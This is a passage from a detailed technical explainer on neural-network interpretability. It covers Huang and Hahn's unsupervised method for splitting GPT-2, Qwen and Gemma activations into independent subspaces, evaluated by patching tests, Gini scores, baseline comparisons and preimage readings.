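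Re-mixing did not help in preliminary runs on language models, so the main language model experiments do not use it. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, compared with 64 in the largest toy network, so its partitions are probably local minima too. They can still be useful, since even the imperfect solutions in the toy networks separated the groups to a considerable degree.

### Other objectives and procedures

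In the toy networks, cosine distance gave worse results than Euclidean distance, and squaring the distances did not help either. In GPT-2 Small, cosine and Euclidean distance scored within 0.02 of each other with smaller searches. With the largest search and a threshold of 0.04, cosine distance scored 0.65, compared with 0.71 for Euclidean distance.

A second variant splits blocks instead of merging them. It starts with the whole space and trains a separate rotation for each of several ways to divide it in two, such as 25% and 75%, or two halves. It keeps the division with the lowest normalized mutual information, then tries to split each part in the same way until no part divides well enough. The splits form a tree, so a researcher can examine coarse or fine subspaces. The drawback is that the method discards most of the rotations it trains. In a preliminary run on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small,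 four rounds produced 12 blocks of between 12 and 162 dimensions. Information about a starting year, which NDM placed mainly in a block of 64 dimensions, ended up mainly in the block of 162. Huang and Hahn judged the results no better than those of merging, although training took longer.

They also tried to minimize mutual information more directly, using a second neural network T. It receives one vector from each of two blocks and learns to give high scores when both come from the same activation and low scores when they come from different ones. The quantity

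E_same[T] − log E_different[exp(T)]

can never exceed the mutual information between the blocks, and it reaches that value if T is as good as possible. The method trains T to increase this quantity and R to decrease it. When Huang and Hahn checked the blocks with the nearest-neighbour estimator, the mutual information had not fallen significantly. One difficulty is that a poorly trained T underestimates the mutual information. R can then lower the score by moving to blocks whose dependence T fails to detect.

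A simpler game uses two networks that predict each block from the other, while R changes to make their predictions worse. This worked better than the previous method, but it was harder to train than the splitting variant and left much more mutual information between the blocks. It can also miss dependence between the blocks, as the earlier square with corners at (±1, ±1) shows. At 45°, the best prediction for either coordinate is 0, whatever the value of the other, so the prediction error is as large as at 0°. The game therefore gives both angles the same score, although the coordinates at 45° share 1 bit of information. Huang and Hahn caution that both methods may have done poorly because they were hard to train rather than because of their objectives.

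### How many subspaces there are

The number of subspaces that NDM finds depends partly on the activations and partly on the user's choices. In the toy network with four groups, any threshold between 0.03 and 0.49 would have led to the same first merges, so the data settled the matter. In GPT-2 Small there seems to be no such gap. The counts below are for layers 4, 6, 8 and 9, in that order, with the largest search:

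| Merging threshold | Rounds every 4,000 steps | Rounds every 8,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5, 6, 5, 6 | 9, 9, 9, 9 |
| 0.03 | 7, 9, 8, 10 | 9, 9, 9, 10 |
| 0.04 | 10, 10, 12, 13 | 11, 11, 12, 13 |
| 0.05 | 10, 13, 15, 16 | 12, 15, 14, 15 |

The row of nines probably comes from the step limit. With 8,000 steps between rounds, only ten rounds fit before training ends at step 100,000. If the algorithm rounds S/8 down, the number of blocks can fall no faster than 24, 21, 19, 17, 15, 14, 13, 12, 11, 10, 9. Merging therefore had not finished in these runs, and with more frequent rounds the same threshold gave five or six blocks.

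At the chosen threshold of 0.04, the two schedules nearly agree, so the counts there depend little on timing. The differences between layers are also fairly stable. In all 12 combinations with a threshold of 0.04 or 0.05, including those with smaller searches, layer 4 had the fewest blocks and layer 9 had the most, counting ties. NDM thus provides some evidence that layer 9 divides more finely than layer 4, but not that layer 9 contains exactly 13 subspaces.

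The starting block size also limits the partition. In GPT-2 Small, starting with blocks of 32 dimensions allows at most 24 subspaces and makes the size of each a multiple of 32. A variable with only a few values, such as whether a text is positive or negative, may need just one or two dimensions and would have to share its block with something else. Huang and Hahn usually set the starting size to half the dimension of an attention head. They consider this choice very important but did not test other sizes extensively because of the compute required.

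The choice of text also affects the scores. Huang and Hahn collected GPT-2 Small's activations on MiniPile, a small but varied text collection, and for comparison on OpenWebText, which resembles the model's original training data. Scores were lower with OpenWebText in all six comparisons, by 0.04 to 0.11. They suspect this is because MiniPile is more diverse. That would fit the need for a sample with few accidental associations.

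## Whether known variables in GPT-2 fall into single subspaces

Unlike the toy networks, GPT-2 Small has no known feature groups to check a partition against, but researchers have worked out a few of its circuits in enough detail to know which information is present at which token after which layer. If the blocks of a partition correspond to the network's variables, patching in a different value for one piece of this information should change the output when the patch covers one particular block and have almost no effect when it covers any other. Huang and Hahn based five tests on this prediction.

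### Two circuits with known contents

The first circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The task is known as indirect object identification, because the missing word is the person who receives the drink. The subject, John, appears twice, and the model has to name the other person. Wang and colleagues traced the circuit in 2022, and Huang and Hahn summarize it in four steps, counting GPT-2 Small's layers from 0 to 11:

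1. At "went", the token after the first "John", attention heads copy in the name that came just before. This is complete after layer 4.
2. At the second "John", induction heads put their weight on "went", because the previous token stored there matches the current one. They retrieve the position of the first "John", meaning whether it came before or after "Mary". Other heads find the repeated name directly and add similar information. This is complete after layer 6.
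3. At the last token, "to", a third set of heads retrieves the subject's name and position from the second "John". This is complete after layer 8.
4. In later layers, name mover heads use this information to avoid "John". They put their weight on "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

The second circuit handles prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any number above 32 is a sensible continuation. Hanna and colleagues found in 2023 that attention heads in layers 5 to 9 bring the "32" to the last token, and MLP layers 8 to 11 make later years more likely.

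### When to patch

A patch has to come after the information has arrived and before later layers have used it. To change the name stored at "went" as the previous token, the patch should come directly after layer 4, when all the heads that supply the name have run and none of the heads that use it have. If it comes after layer 3, a head in layer 4 copies the original name in again, and patching even the right block seems to have no effect. If it comes after layer 5, some induction heads have already read the original name, and the patch affects only one induction head, in layer 6.

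Huang and Hahn chose the other sites by the same rule, but the greater-than circuit only partly satisfies it. Its heads keep delivering the year until layer 9, but by then the MLPs in layers 8 and 9 have already started to use it. The activation after layer 9 therefore contains some of these MLPs' results as well as the year.

| Test | Information changed | Tokens patched | Layer | Blocks found by NDM | Corrupted input |
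|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Previous token | Those after each name in the first clause | 4 | 11 | Positions swapped |
| 2 | Subject's position | Second mention of the subject | 6 | 11 | Positions swapped |
| 3 | Subject's position | Last token | 8 | 12 | Positions swapped |
| 4 | Subject's name | Last token | 8 | 12 | Names swapped |
| 5 | Last two digits of the starting year | Last token | 9 | 13 | Digits replaced with 01 |

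Swapping the positions changes the first clause to "When John and Mary went to the store" and leaves the rest the same, so the subject is still John, but he now comes first. Swapping the names changes the whole sentence to "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", so the subject is now Mary, but she comes second, as John did before.

In test 1, a successful patch makes it look as though "went" follows "Mary" and "and" follows "John". At the second "John", the induction heads then match "and" and retrieve the wrong position. As a result, the name movers avoid "Mary" and the model shifts towards answering "John".

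For the first four tests, the effect of a patch is how much it reduces the difference between two scores, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". For test 5, it is the drop in the total probability of all valid years, which are 33 to 99 in the example. With "01" as the starting year, 02 to 32 are valid too, so the model should have little preference for 33 to 99 over them. Huang and Hahn averaged each effect over 1,000 prompts with randomly chosen templates and names or years. They had trained the partitions with NDM on activations from ordinary text, not from these prompts.

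### From 13 effects to one number

Test 5 produces one effect for each of the 13 blocks after layer 9. In percentage points of probability, from largest to smallest, they are

29.7, 5.4, 1.9, 1.8, 1.2, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3.

One block of 64 dimensions accounts for 66% of the total of 45.0. To summarize such lists, Huang and Hahn use the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. For effects Δ₁ to Δ_S, it is

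G = Σ_s Σ_t |Δ_s − Δ_t| / (2S Σ_s Δ_s).

The numerator adds up the differences in effect between all pairs of blocks. In test 5, the 12 differences that involve the largest effect sum to 341.1. Another 11 involve the second-largest effect, 5.4, and sum to 49.5. The other 55 sum to 30.0, for a total of 420.6. The formula counts each pair twice, so G = 2 × 420.6 / (2 × 13 × 45.0) ≈ 0.72.

If all blocks have the same effect, every difference is zero and so is G. If one block has the whole effect Δ, its effect differs by Δ from that of each of the S − 1 others, and G = 2(S − 1)Δ / (2SΔ) = (S − 1)/S. The highest possible score is therefore 0.92 with 13 blocks, 0.91 with 11 and 0.86 with seven, which puts partitions with few blocks at a slight disadvantage.

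Huang and Hahn consider a score above 0.6 satisfactory, a threshold they chose by looking at examples, including the list above. At around 0.5, they found the effect concentrated in quite a few blocks, and below 0.3 they saw no significant concentration. But a score above 0.6 does not guarantee a single dominant block. If k of S blocks share the effect equally and the others have none, G is (S − k)/S, so an effect shared equally by five of 13 blocks would score 8/13 ≈ 0.62 and pass.

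Tests 1, 3 and 5 each have one clearly dominant block, although in test 3 the second block also matters. In test 1, the largest effect is 3.60 and the second largest is 0.03. A drop of 3.60 in the score difference divides the odds of "Mary" over "John" by about 37. In test 3, the three largest effects are 2.31, 0.78 and 0.30.

Test 1 also shows how much the choice of axes matters. When Huang and Hahn split the space along the original axes into blocks of the same sizes, the largest effect was 0.39. All 11 effects added up to 2.04, less than the effect of the single NDM block. This may be partly because each patch changes only part of the stored name, and the rest still matches "John" well enough for the induction heads to put most of their attention weight on the right position.

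### Correcting for size and variance

A partition can score well without separating anything. Suppose every dimension contributes equally to the effect, and the 768 dimensions are split into one block of 756 and 12 blocks of one dimension each. The large block has 756 times the effect of any other, so G is 0.91, close to the maximum of 0.92, even though that block holds almost all the information in the network's representation at that point. Under the same assumption, the more moderate block sizes that NDM found after layer 9 would still give a score of 0.27.

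Huang and Hahn therefore compute a second score after dividing each effect by the block's number of dimensions. In the example, this gives all 13 blocks the same value, and G falls to 0. In test 5, the dominant block still has 46.4 units per dimension, compared with 4.2 for the next block, and the score is 0.67.

Using PCA to pack most of the variance into a few dimensions could defeat this correction. A small block with most of the variance might have a large effect per dimension for every kind of information, whereas a variable's block should have a large effect only for information about that variable. The third score therefore divides each effect by the block's total variance. In test 5, this score is 0.78.

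Dividing effects by variance does not always correct for block size, so a partition also needs to be checked by dividing by dimension. In a PCA partition after layer 6, the raw effects in test 2 scored 0.46, largely because bigger blocks had bigger effects. Dividing by dimension lowered the score to 0.22. Dividing by variance instead gave 0.52, because ten of the 11 blocks had similar variances despite their different sizes, so most of the inequality remained. Huang and Hahn say a good partition should do well on all three scores, but their headline figure is the average of all 15 scores (three for each test), so a high score can make up for a low one.

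### Comparison with other partitions

The averages over the five tests are:

| Partition | Raw effect | Per dimension | Per unit of variance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDM | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Clusters of SAE features | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| PCA, most variance in the smallest blocks | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| PCA, least variance in the smallest blocks | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
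| Original axes | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Random rotation | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

PCA, the original axes and the random rotation all used the block sizes that NDM had found, so differences in size cannot explain why NDM did much better. The right sizes help little without the right directions, and ranking directions by variance, as PCA does, closes only part of the gap.

The partition built from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is NDM's strongest competitor and almost matches it on raw effects, averaging 0.68 compared with 0.69. NDM's lead comes from the two corrected scores, especially the per-dimension score. This is probably because the SAE-based blocks with the largest effects are also large, so they contain much besides the relevant information. If so, the two methods are about equally good at keeping a variable in a single subspace, but NDM uses a smaller one.

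### Building subspaces from dictionary features

An SAE provides thousands of separate directions, so Huang and Hahn first had to turn them into a partition. They adapted the clustering method that Engels and colleagues had used to find the circles of weekdays and months:

1. Group the dictionary's directions into clusters by cosine similarity, and rank the clusters by size or by how similar their members are.
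2. Take the first cluster and rebuild the activations from its directions alone, leaving out any that come to zero.
3. Find the main directions of these rebuilt activations with singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA. Keep those whose singular value (a measure of how far the data extend in that direction) exceeds a chosen fraction of the largest. They span the first subspace.
4. Repeat with the next cluster, but first remove the part of its rebuilt activations that lies in subspaces already chosen. This keeps all the subspaces perpendicular.
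5. Stop when the subspaces fill all 768 dimensions. If the clusters run out first, add the remaining directions.

The result depends on the order of the clusters. Each cluster can take only directions that pass the cutoff and that earlier clusters have not taken, so when two clusters overlap, the earlier one gets the shared part. The comparison therefore evaluates one way of extracting a partition from an SAE, and a better way might score higher.

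The best version had 7 to 9 subspaces per layer, compared with NDM's 11 to 13, so its maximum score was lower. This explains little of the difference, because dividing every score by its maximum narrows the overall gap only from 0.15 to 0.13. Another version had 9 to 12 subspaces per layer and also averaged 0.56.

Huang and Hahn originally left SAEs out of the comparison because patching individual dictionary features is a different kind of experiment. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for "the previous token is John" and another for "the previous token is Mary", and we want to replace John with Mary. Patching only the Mary feature would leave both active, and patching only the John feature would leave neither active. A proper replacement has to change both, which requires knowing that they are alternatives.

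### Where the variables do not separate

The averages conceal large differences between the tests:

| Test | NDM: raw | NDM: per dimension | NDM: per variance | SAE: raw | SAE: per dimension | SAE: per variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Previous token | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 2. Position, second mention | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 3. Position, last token | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
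| 4. Name, last token | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| 5. Starting year | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

NDM exceeds 0.6 on all three scores in tests 1, 2 and 5, while the SAE-based partition doesn't in any test. But both of NDM's weak results come from layer 8, where the SAE-based subspaces have higher raw scores for the subject's position and much higher ones for its name. In test 3, the other SAE-based version that averages 0.56 overall has a higher average than NDM (0.61 compared with 0.57).

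The 0.38 in test 3 may be partly an artefact. The dominant block has only 32 dimensions, and nearly all its activations point in a similar direction, but their norms are extremely large at the end-of-text marker. In a similar block after layer 4, the norm there is about 2,000. If one token in 1,000 were a marker, the markers alone would add about 0.001 × 2,000² = 4,000 to the variance, whereas 11 of the 13 blocks after layer 9 have a total variance between 300 and 2,700. Dividing by variance would then penalize the block for a few tokens that have nothing to do with the position of a name. Leaving the markers out of the variance calculation would test this.

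The Test 4 result is harder to dismiss, because Huang and Hahn interpret a raw score of 0.50 to mean that several blocks share the effect. GPT-2 Small may store different aspects of a name in different subspaces, in which case a perfect partition would also score low, or NDM may have split a single variable. The high raw score of the SAE-based partition suggests that one subspace can hold most of the information about the name, but the score may be high only because that subspace is large.

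DAS, a supervised method, could help decide between these explanations by searching directly for the 64-dimensional subspace whose replacement best changes the subject's name. If it found one with nearly the whole effect, NDM would have missed a compact variable. All the partitions in the comparison are unsupervised, so the results show how much better NDM does than simple alternatives, but not how close it comes to the best possible partition.

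The Gini coefficient also does not depend on which block has the largest effect. Tests 3 and 4 use the same partition after layer 8, and ideally the subject's position and name would have their largest effects in different blocks. But the partition could still score well on both tests if a single block carried both variables. The corrections for size and variance make this less likely, since such a block would have to be compact, but they do not rule it out. Comparing the two lists of effects block by block would show whether it happens.

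### How much the score depends on the choices

Huang and Hahn selected the best of 24 combinations of settings on the same five tests they used to evaluate NDM, so the 0.71 is likely to be somewhat higher than NDM would score on new tests. Across all 24 combinations, the median score was 0.63, and 18 scored above 0.6. Even the lowest score, 0.52, was well above the 0.38 of the better PCA partition.

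Selection doesn't explain the lead over the SAE-based partition either, because Huang and Hahn also used the five tests to choose that partition. They chose it from 13 usable combinations of settings, which scored between 0.31 and 0.56, with a median of 0.47. The two methods' medians differ by 0.16, about as much as their best results do.

Small differences in score mean less, because each combination produced only one partition per layer and it is unknown how much the score would vary if the training were repeated with the same settings. More steps between merging rounds usually raised the score, but in one of 12 comparisons it fell from 0.66 to 0.61, which could easily be random variation. Two combinations tied at 0.71 after rounding, one with 11 to 13 blocks per layer and the other with 12 to 15, so the tests don't show which number of blocks is right.

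The lower scores on OpenWebText are a more serious concern. With the chosen settings, the score fell from 0.71 to 0.61, barely above the bar. Only tests 2 to 5 declined. The previous token remained just as concentrated, which makes it the best-supported variable in the suite. For the other variables, the network seems to divide differently depending on the text it processes. However, Huang and Hahn tried only six combinations of settings on OpenWebText, all in the range that had worked well on MiniPile. Settings tuned for OpenWebText might recover part of the loss.

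The five tests also overlap. Four come from one circuit and use similar sentences about two people, and two of those four concern the same fact, the subject's position, at different tokens. The suite thus covers four kinds of information in one small model from 2019. It doesn't test variables such as topic or grammatical role, for which no known circuit provides an answer. The patches used in the tests may also be misleading in the way that *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* described.

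### Independent replications

NDM appeared in August 2025, and the paper passed peer review for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, but reviewers do not normally repeat the experiments. A limited literature search in October 2026 found no independent replication and no published criticism of the method, so all the scores for NDM come from the people who developed it. The search found only one citing work, *From Directions to Regions* (2026), which briefly mentions NDM among earlier attempts to find structure beyond single directions. That paper models activation space as a collection of local regions instead.

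Huang and Hahn have released their code and the trained matrices, so another group could start by testing the existing GPT-2 Small partitions on a circuit that was not used to choose the settings. This would require no training. New training runs with different random seeds would show whether NDM finds the same blocks each time.

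## What individual subspaces encode

The patching tests locate a few known pieces of information but don't show what most of each partition encodes. To find out what the other blocks hold, Huang and Hahn took single activations, found other inputs that produce nearly the same activation in the same block, and looked for what those inputs have in common.

### Reading an activation from its preimage

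*InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to interpret an activation by examining its preimage, the set of inputs that produce it. Whatever these inputs share is the information that later layers can get from the activation. For example, if an activation encodes only that the subject of a sentence is John, then "John is on leave today" and "John has a cute dog" are both in its preimage.

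In a real network, two inputs rarely produce exactly the same activation, so the definition allows for small differences:

B = {x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε}.

Here z is the activation under study, f(x) is the activation that input x produces at the same place, and D is a measure of distance. The researcher chooses D and the threshold ε. Huang and colleagues varied ε until they could read coherent concepts from the results.

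One example is a small transformer that counts how often a letter occurs in a string. After the first attention layer, strings with three g's and strings with four still produced similar activations. After the next MLP layer, the preimage of a string with three g's contained only strings with three, so the MLP had made the count more precise. One layer later, at the position where the model gives its answer, the preimage also included strings with three of some other letter, so the model had kept the count but largely dropped the letter's identity. Patching confirmed that the count reaches the answer by this route.

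Huang and colleagues found members of a preimage by training a second network to generate candidate inputs from an activation, then running each candidate through the original model to measure its actual distance from that activation. This check removes false members, but it can't find inputs that the second network failed to generate. If all the inputs a researcher sees happen to be about law, the activation will seem to encode "law", even if inputs on other subjects would have matched just as well.

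Huang and Hahn instead search a database of stored activations. They ran GPT-2 Small on 2,000 texts from MiniPile and 2,000 prompts for the two known circuits, and stored 1,178,970 activations at each of four layers. They then rotated the activations, cut them into blocks, and built a separate database for each block. For a chosen activation, they usually retrieve every entry whose cosine similarity to it is above 0.85, meaning the two vectors are less than about 32 degrees apart, whatever their lengths.

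The method works better in a subspace than in the whole space because inputs have to match the original activation in fewer ways. Suppose an activation has four parts of equal length, for the current token, the previous token, the position and the topic. Another activation that matches three of them perfectly and is perpendicular in the fourth has a similarity of 0.75, which is below the threshold. In the whole space, almost the only inputs that pass would be near copies of the original text, and we would learn little from them because they share everything with it.

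Parts of unequal length cause the opposite problem. If one part has length 10 and another has length 3, an activation that matches the long part and is perpendicular in the short one has a similarity of 100/109 ≈ 0.92. It passes, so the preimage reveals nothing about the short part. Huang and Hahn point out that an attention head may read only a small subspace, so even a short part can strongly affect it.

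### Eleven subspaces after layer 4

After layer 4, the preimage of the token "a" in "under a different licence" differs between subspaces. In subspace 2 (96 dimensions), it consists of other occurrences of "a". In subspace 6 (64 dimensions), it consists of various tokens that come directly after "under". In subspace 7 (32 dimensions), the tokens and topics vary, but all the positions are around 118. In subspace 8 (32 dimensions), the texts are about licences and permissions.

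A single token can't show whether each subspace always holds the same kind of information, so Huang and Hahn also examined neighbouring tokens. For "under", "a", "different" and "licence", subspace 2 gave the token itself. Subspace 6 gave the previous token, such as "under" at "a" and "different" at "licence". Subspace 7 gave the token's position, which was about 117 for "under" and 119 for "different", and 384 and 565 for tokens much further into a text. Subspace 8 also distinguished software development, detailed medical or physical processes, and online advertisements urging the reader to act.

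Two of these readings were less clear. At "licence", subspace 2 had too few neighbours above 0.85, so Huang and Hahn lowered the threshold to 0.75. They suspect the subspace encodes more than the current token there. At "under", subspace 6 seemed to hold the previous two tokens, "copyrighted" and "work". With the threshold at 0.7, some retrieved texts had "work" just before the matched token and others had "COPYRIGHT".

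The identification of subspace 6 is the most secure because it is supported both by reading and by the patching test for the previous token, in which this subspace had the dominant effect.

Five subspaces encode recent local context, usually the last one or two tokens. They are subspaces 0 and 1 (128 dimensions each), 2 and 3 (96 each) and 5 (64), which together take up two-thirds of the 768 dimensions. The differences between them are subtle. At "John" in one prompt, subspace 1 matched other occurrences of "John" itself, while subspace 0 matched first names in texts that had already mentioned another name. In "for a while", subspace 0 encoded the current token at "for" and at "a", but the whole phrase at "while". Huang and Hahn therefore describe its content as the current unit of meaning, which may be longer than a token.

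Five of the subspaces depend on the most recent tokens, even though the method is designed to make subspaces independent. The merging rule permits this because, at the threshold used for GPT-2 Small, two blocks of 128 dimensions merge only if their mutual information exceeds 0.04 × 256 ≈ 10.2 nats, or 14.8 bits. Identifying one of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens takes at most 15.6 bits, and less on average because some tokens are much more common than others. Two large blocks could therefore both identify the current token almost completely and stay separate.

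Of the remaining three subspaces, Huang and Hahn associate subspace 4 (64 dimensions) with repetition, but they could not explain subspaces 9 and 10 (32 dimensions each).

### Where the content seems to change

If subspaces correspond to variables that the model uses, each should hold the same kind of information for every input. Huang and Hahn report that this is usually true, but subspace 4 holds different kinds of information for different inputs. When a fairly uncommon token such as "water" has already occurred several times, the subspace's preimage contains other repeated tokens, regardless of which tokens they are. When the current token is common or has not occurred before, the preimage contains other occurrences of the same token. For example, when the token was "ac", which had not appeared earlier in the text, the subspace held "ac".

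"Finding Interpretable Subspaces in Neural Network Representations Without Labels" suggests two explanations for why the subspace encodes both the current token and repetition. The model may store the current token there by default and overwrite it when it detects a repetition. A repetition signal would be useful to the induction heads in later layers, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Alternatively, NDM may have failed to separate a repetition subspace from a current-token subspace.

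Cosine similarity would produce the same pattern even if the block still encoded the token when it was repeated. Suppose the block contains a token part of length 3 and a repetition part that has length 10 for repeated tokens and 0 otherwise. Two different repeated tokens then have a similarity of about 0.92 even if their token parts are perpendicular, so they appear in the same preimage. Without repetition, only the token parts remain, so different tokens separate. One could test this explanation by subtracting the part that repeated tokens share and checking whether the rest still identifies the token. If it does, the block holds two variables and needs a further split.

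Subspace 9 is hard to interpret for a different reason. Nearly all its activations point in a similar direction, so almost every input is in the preimage of every other. The activations differ mainly in length, which is typically between 10 and 50. The length is almost always small in the middle of a word that spans several tokens and extremely large at the end-of-text marker. Huang and Hahn could not work out what the length represents. Subspace 10 shows a weaker form of the same pattern.

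A block with this pattern can still be important. One example is the dominant block in test 3, after layer 8. Patching shows that it carries the position of the subject in sentences about two people, but this isn't apparent from its preimages. Huang and Hahn suggest that the block may belong to a more general mechanism, such as a signal not to attend to a certain part of the context. Such a signal would be hard to recognize from the inputs alone.

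The choice of distance may also explain the unreadable blocks, which might hold ordinary variables that this version of the method can't detect. Cosine similarity ignores length, and a large shared direction hides small differences. If every activation has a common part of length 10, and a variable adds either +2 or −2 at right angles to it, activations with opposite values still have a similarity of 96/104 ≈ 0.92. Subtracting the average activation first would expose the difference. Another option is Euclidean distance, which Huang and colleagues used for the letter-counting model and for a model that adds numbers.

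### Thirteen subspaces after layer 9

Huang and Hahn also tried to interpret every subspace after layer 9. The numbering restarts at each layer, so subspace 4 after layer 9 has no special connection with subspace 4 after layer 4.

| Content | After layer 4 | After layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Local context | 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 (512 dimensions) | 0, 1, 2, 3, 8 (416 dimensions) |
| Previous token | 6 (64) | No separate subspace |
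| Repetition | 4 (64) | No separate subspace |
| Induction output | No separate subspace | 4 (64) |
| Position | 7 (32) | 7 (32) |
| Topic or main object described | 8 (32) | 5 (64) |
| Grammatical role | No separate subspace | 6 (64) |
| Unexplained | 9, 10 (64) | 9, 10, 11, 12 (128) |

Local context takes up fewer dimensions than before but covers longer stretches of text, such as a clause. Subspace 6, for instance, reflects whether the current token is a subject, or begins or ends a clause, though its distinctions do not always match those of human grammar. The previous token no longer has its own block. It may now be part of the broader local context, but the readings are inconclusive.

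Huang and Hahn conclude that subspace 4 holds the output of induction, meaning a token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one and may follow again. Patching this subspace had by far the largest effect in the test of the starting year, but its content isn't limited to years. In one text it held roughly "79", and its preimage included both prompts about years and ordinary prose. Elsewhere it held "10", "ant", or a mixture of "activities" and "performance". Induction also fits the year prompts, because in "from the year 1732 to the year 17", the second "17" repeats the first, which was followed by "32".

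Similarly, in the circuit for names, the block after layer 6 with the largest effect in test 2 also contains induction output. Huang and Hahn selected the examples for that block deliberately, because induction often had nothing to copy. In many of those cases the block held something closer to the current token, and in many others the database contained too few matches to tell what it held. Patching tests thus show where a chosen piece of information is, but the subspace may hold a broader category that includes that information.

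The four unexplained subspaces make up a sixth of the dimensions, twice the share after layer 4. They hold about 43% of the total variance, nearly all of it in subspaces 10 and 11. Extreme values at end-of-text markers may inflate this figure, since subspace 10 resembles the subspace with a single dominant direction after layer 4. In the starting-year test, the four subspaces accounted for only about 8% of the summed effects, but how much they matter for other tasks is unknown. They tend to share little information with the other subspaces, which makes them good by the standard of independence but did not make them interpretable.

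### How reliable the readings are

Preimages are easiest to trust when they can be checked against other evidence. Huang and colleagues applied the original method to the 26 attention heads in the circuit for names, and their interpretation differed from the published one for only three. Preimages from their addition model also showed that the first digit of the answer did not consistently receive a carry from the ones place, which explained every mistake the model made on that digit.

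The interpretations of NDM subspaces have fewer checks of this kind. Most depend on the judgement of Huang and Hahn, who developed the method and report that the preimages are interpretable "most of the time" but do not give a rate. They also used different thresholds for different examples, ranging from 0.7 to 0.99. Sometimes changing the threshold provides extra evidence. In subspace 7, raising it to 0.99 brought the positions even closer together, as expected if the subspace encodes position. But lowering the threshold until enough examples appear makes it easier to find some plausible common theme.

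A fixed cosine similarity threshold of 0.85 would also be easier to exceed by chance in a small block than in a large one. Two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.09, positive or negative, in 128 dimensions and about 0.18 in 32, although real activations are far from random.

The database limits what a reader can notice. It has over a million entries, but they come from only 4,000 inputs, half of which are prompts built from a few templates. The 2,000 ordinary texts contain at most 2,000 tokens at any position, and a rare word may occur only a handful of times. If a preimage contains five examples, they may share a feature that the activation doesn't encode.

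Information from far back in a text is especially hard to identify because the reader has to compare long passages. Huang and Hahn therefore estimated how much each earlier token contributed to the similarity and highlighted the important ones. They found that these scores were of limited use because they usually concentrated too heavily on the most recent token.

Blind scoring would make the interpretations of subspaces much more convincing. One person could describe a subspace from some of its preimages, and another could use only that description to predict which new inputs would have similar activations there. Running the same test on random blocks of equal size would provide a control. Huang and Hahn show interpretations only for NDM partitions, and a random block might also group activations by the current token if that is the strongest signal throughout the space. Interpreting a subspace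 as encoding local context is therefore weaker evidence for NDM than interpreting it as encoding position or topic. A language model might do some of the scoring. In a trial by Huang and colleagues, Claude 3 identified the main information in almost all cases from the addition model, though with some flaws.

### Remembered and stated facts in larger models

No circuit in Qwen2.5-1.5B or Gemma-2-2B was known in enough detail to repeat the GPT-2 tests, so Huang and Hahn used prompts that conflict with what the models learned in training. Each prompt begins with a false statement, such as "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature". It then gives a true statement about the economist A. Michael Spence and repeats the sentence about Planck, but stops before the field. The model can copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics" from training. If these routes use different subspaces,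 patching one subspace should affect only one of them.

Two corrupted prompts each disable one route:

| Prompt | Name in the first sentence | Name in the last sentence | Available source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Max Planck | Max Planck | Both |
| Memory removed | Invented name | Same invented name | Text |
| Text removed | Invented name | Max Planck | Memory |

When an invented name replaces Planck's in both places, the model has no stored fact to retrieve but can still copy "Literature". When only the first occurrence is replaced, the text no longer contains information about Planck, so the model has to use a stored fact. GPT-4o generated the invented names, which resemble real ones and have as many tokens as the names they replace, so every position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other.

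The laureates' names come from RAVEL, which lists 927 prize winners. Huang and Hahn kept those whose field was a single token that the model could name when the prompt contained no false statement. This left 552 people for Qwen and 719 for Gemma. They patched one subspace at a time, at every token position, in the residual stream after the attention heads of layer 11 in Qwen and layer 9 in Gemma.

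Without patching, Qwen gave the answer from the text about 60% of the time. Replacing the entire activation with the one from the memory-removed prompt made Qwen always give that answer. With the activation from the text-removed prompt, it always gave the remembered answer.

Patching only subspace 2, which has 256 of Qwen's 1,536 dimensions, reproduced the first of these results. With values from the memory-removed prompt, Qwen gave the answer from the text every time. With values from the text-removed prompt, it gave the remembered answer as often as it did without patching. Patching subspace 10, which has only 64 dimensions, had the reverse effect, changing only Qwen's use of the text. One route being easier to disrupt could explain either effect alone, but it is harder to explain both that way.

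Gemma also had subspaces with a strong effect for one kind of corruption and a negligible effect for the other. Blocks along the original axes, random axes and PCA directions (in either order) tended to affect both routes. This supports the claim that NDM separates something the simpler methods mix. However, the developers tried several merging thresholds and schedules for each model and say only that they chose the best one, so the published partitions may show a clearer separation than a typical run would.

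The experiment does not show what the subspaces contain. Huang and Hahn say that they "mediate" the two routes, because a subspace could support a route without holding the fact itself. Subspace 10 might signal that the current name has appeared before, which would prompt later heads to copy from the text. Subspace 2 might signal that the name belongs to a known person. A patch from an invented name would then signal that the person is unknown, and the model would use the text instead of recalling a fact. A perfect partition could also include subspaces that both routes need, such as one that holds the person's name.

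Huang and Hahn read subspace 2's preimages on 250 prompts with true statements and 2,000 ordinary texts. Partway through a name, the preimage contained other first names or incomplete names. Once the name was identifiable, it contained other economists, even though the text states a person's field only after the name. This suggests that the subspace encodes the person's remembered field as well as the fact that the person is known. But the threshold was only 0.7, so the subspace probably encodes other information too. Patching in values from a real chemist would test this more directly. If the subspace encodes the field, the answer for Planck should shift towards "Chemistry".

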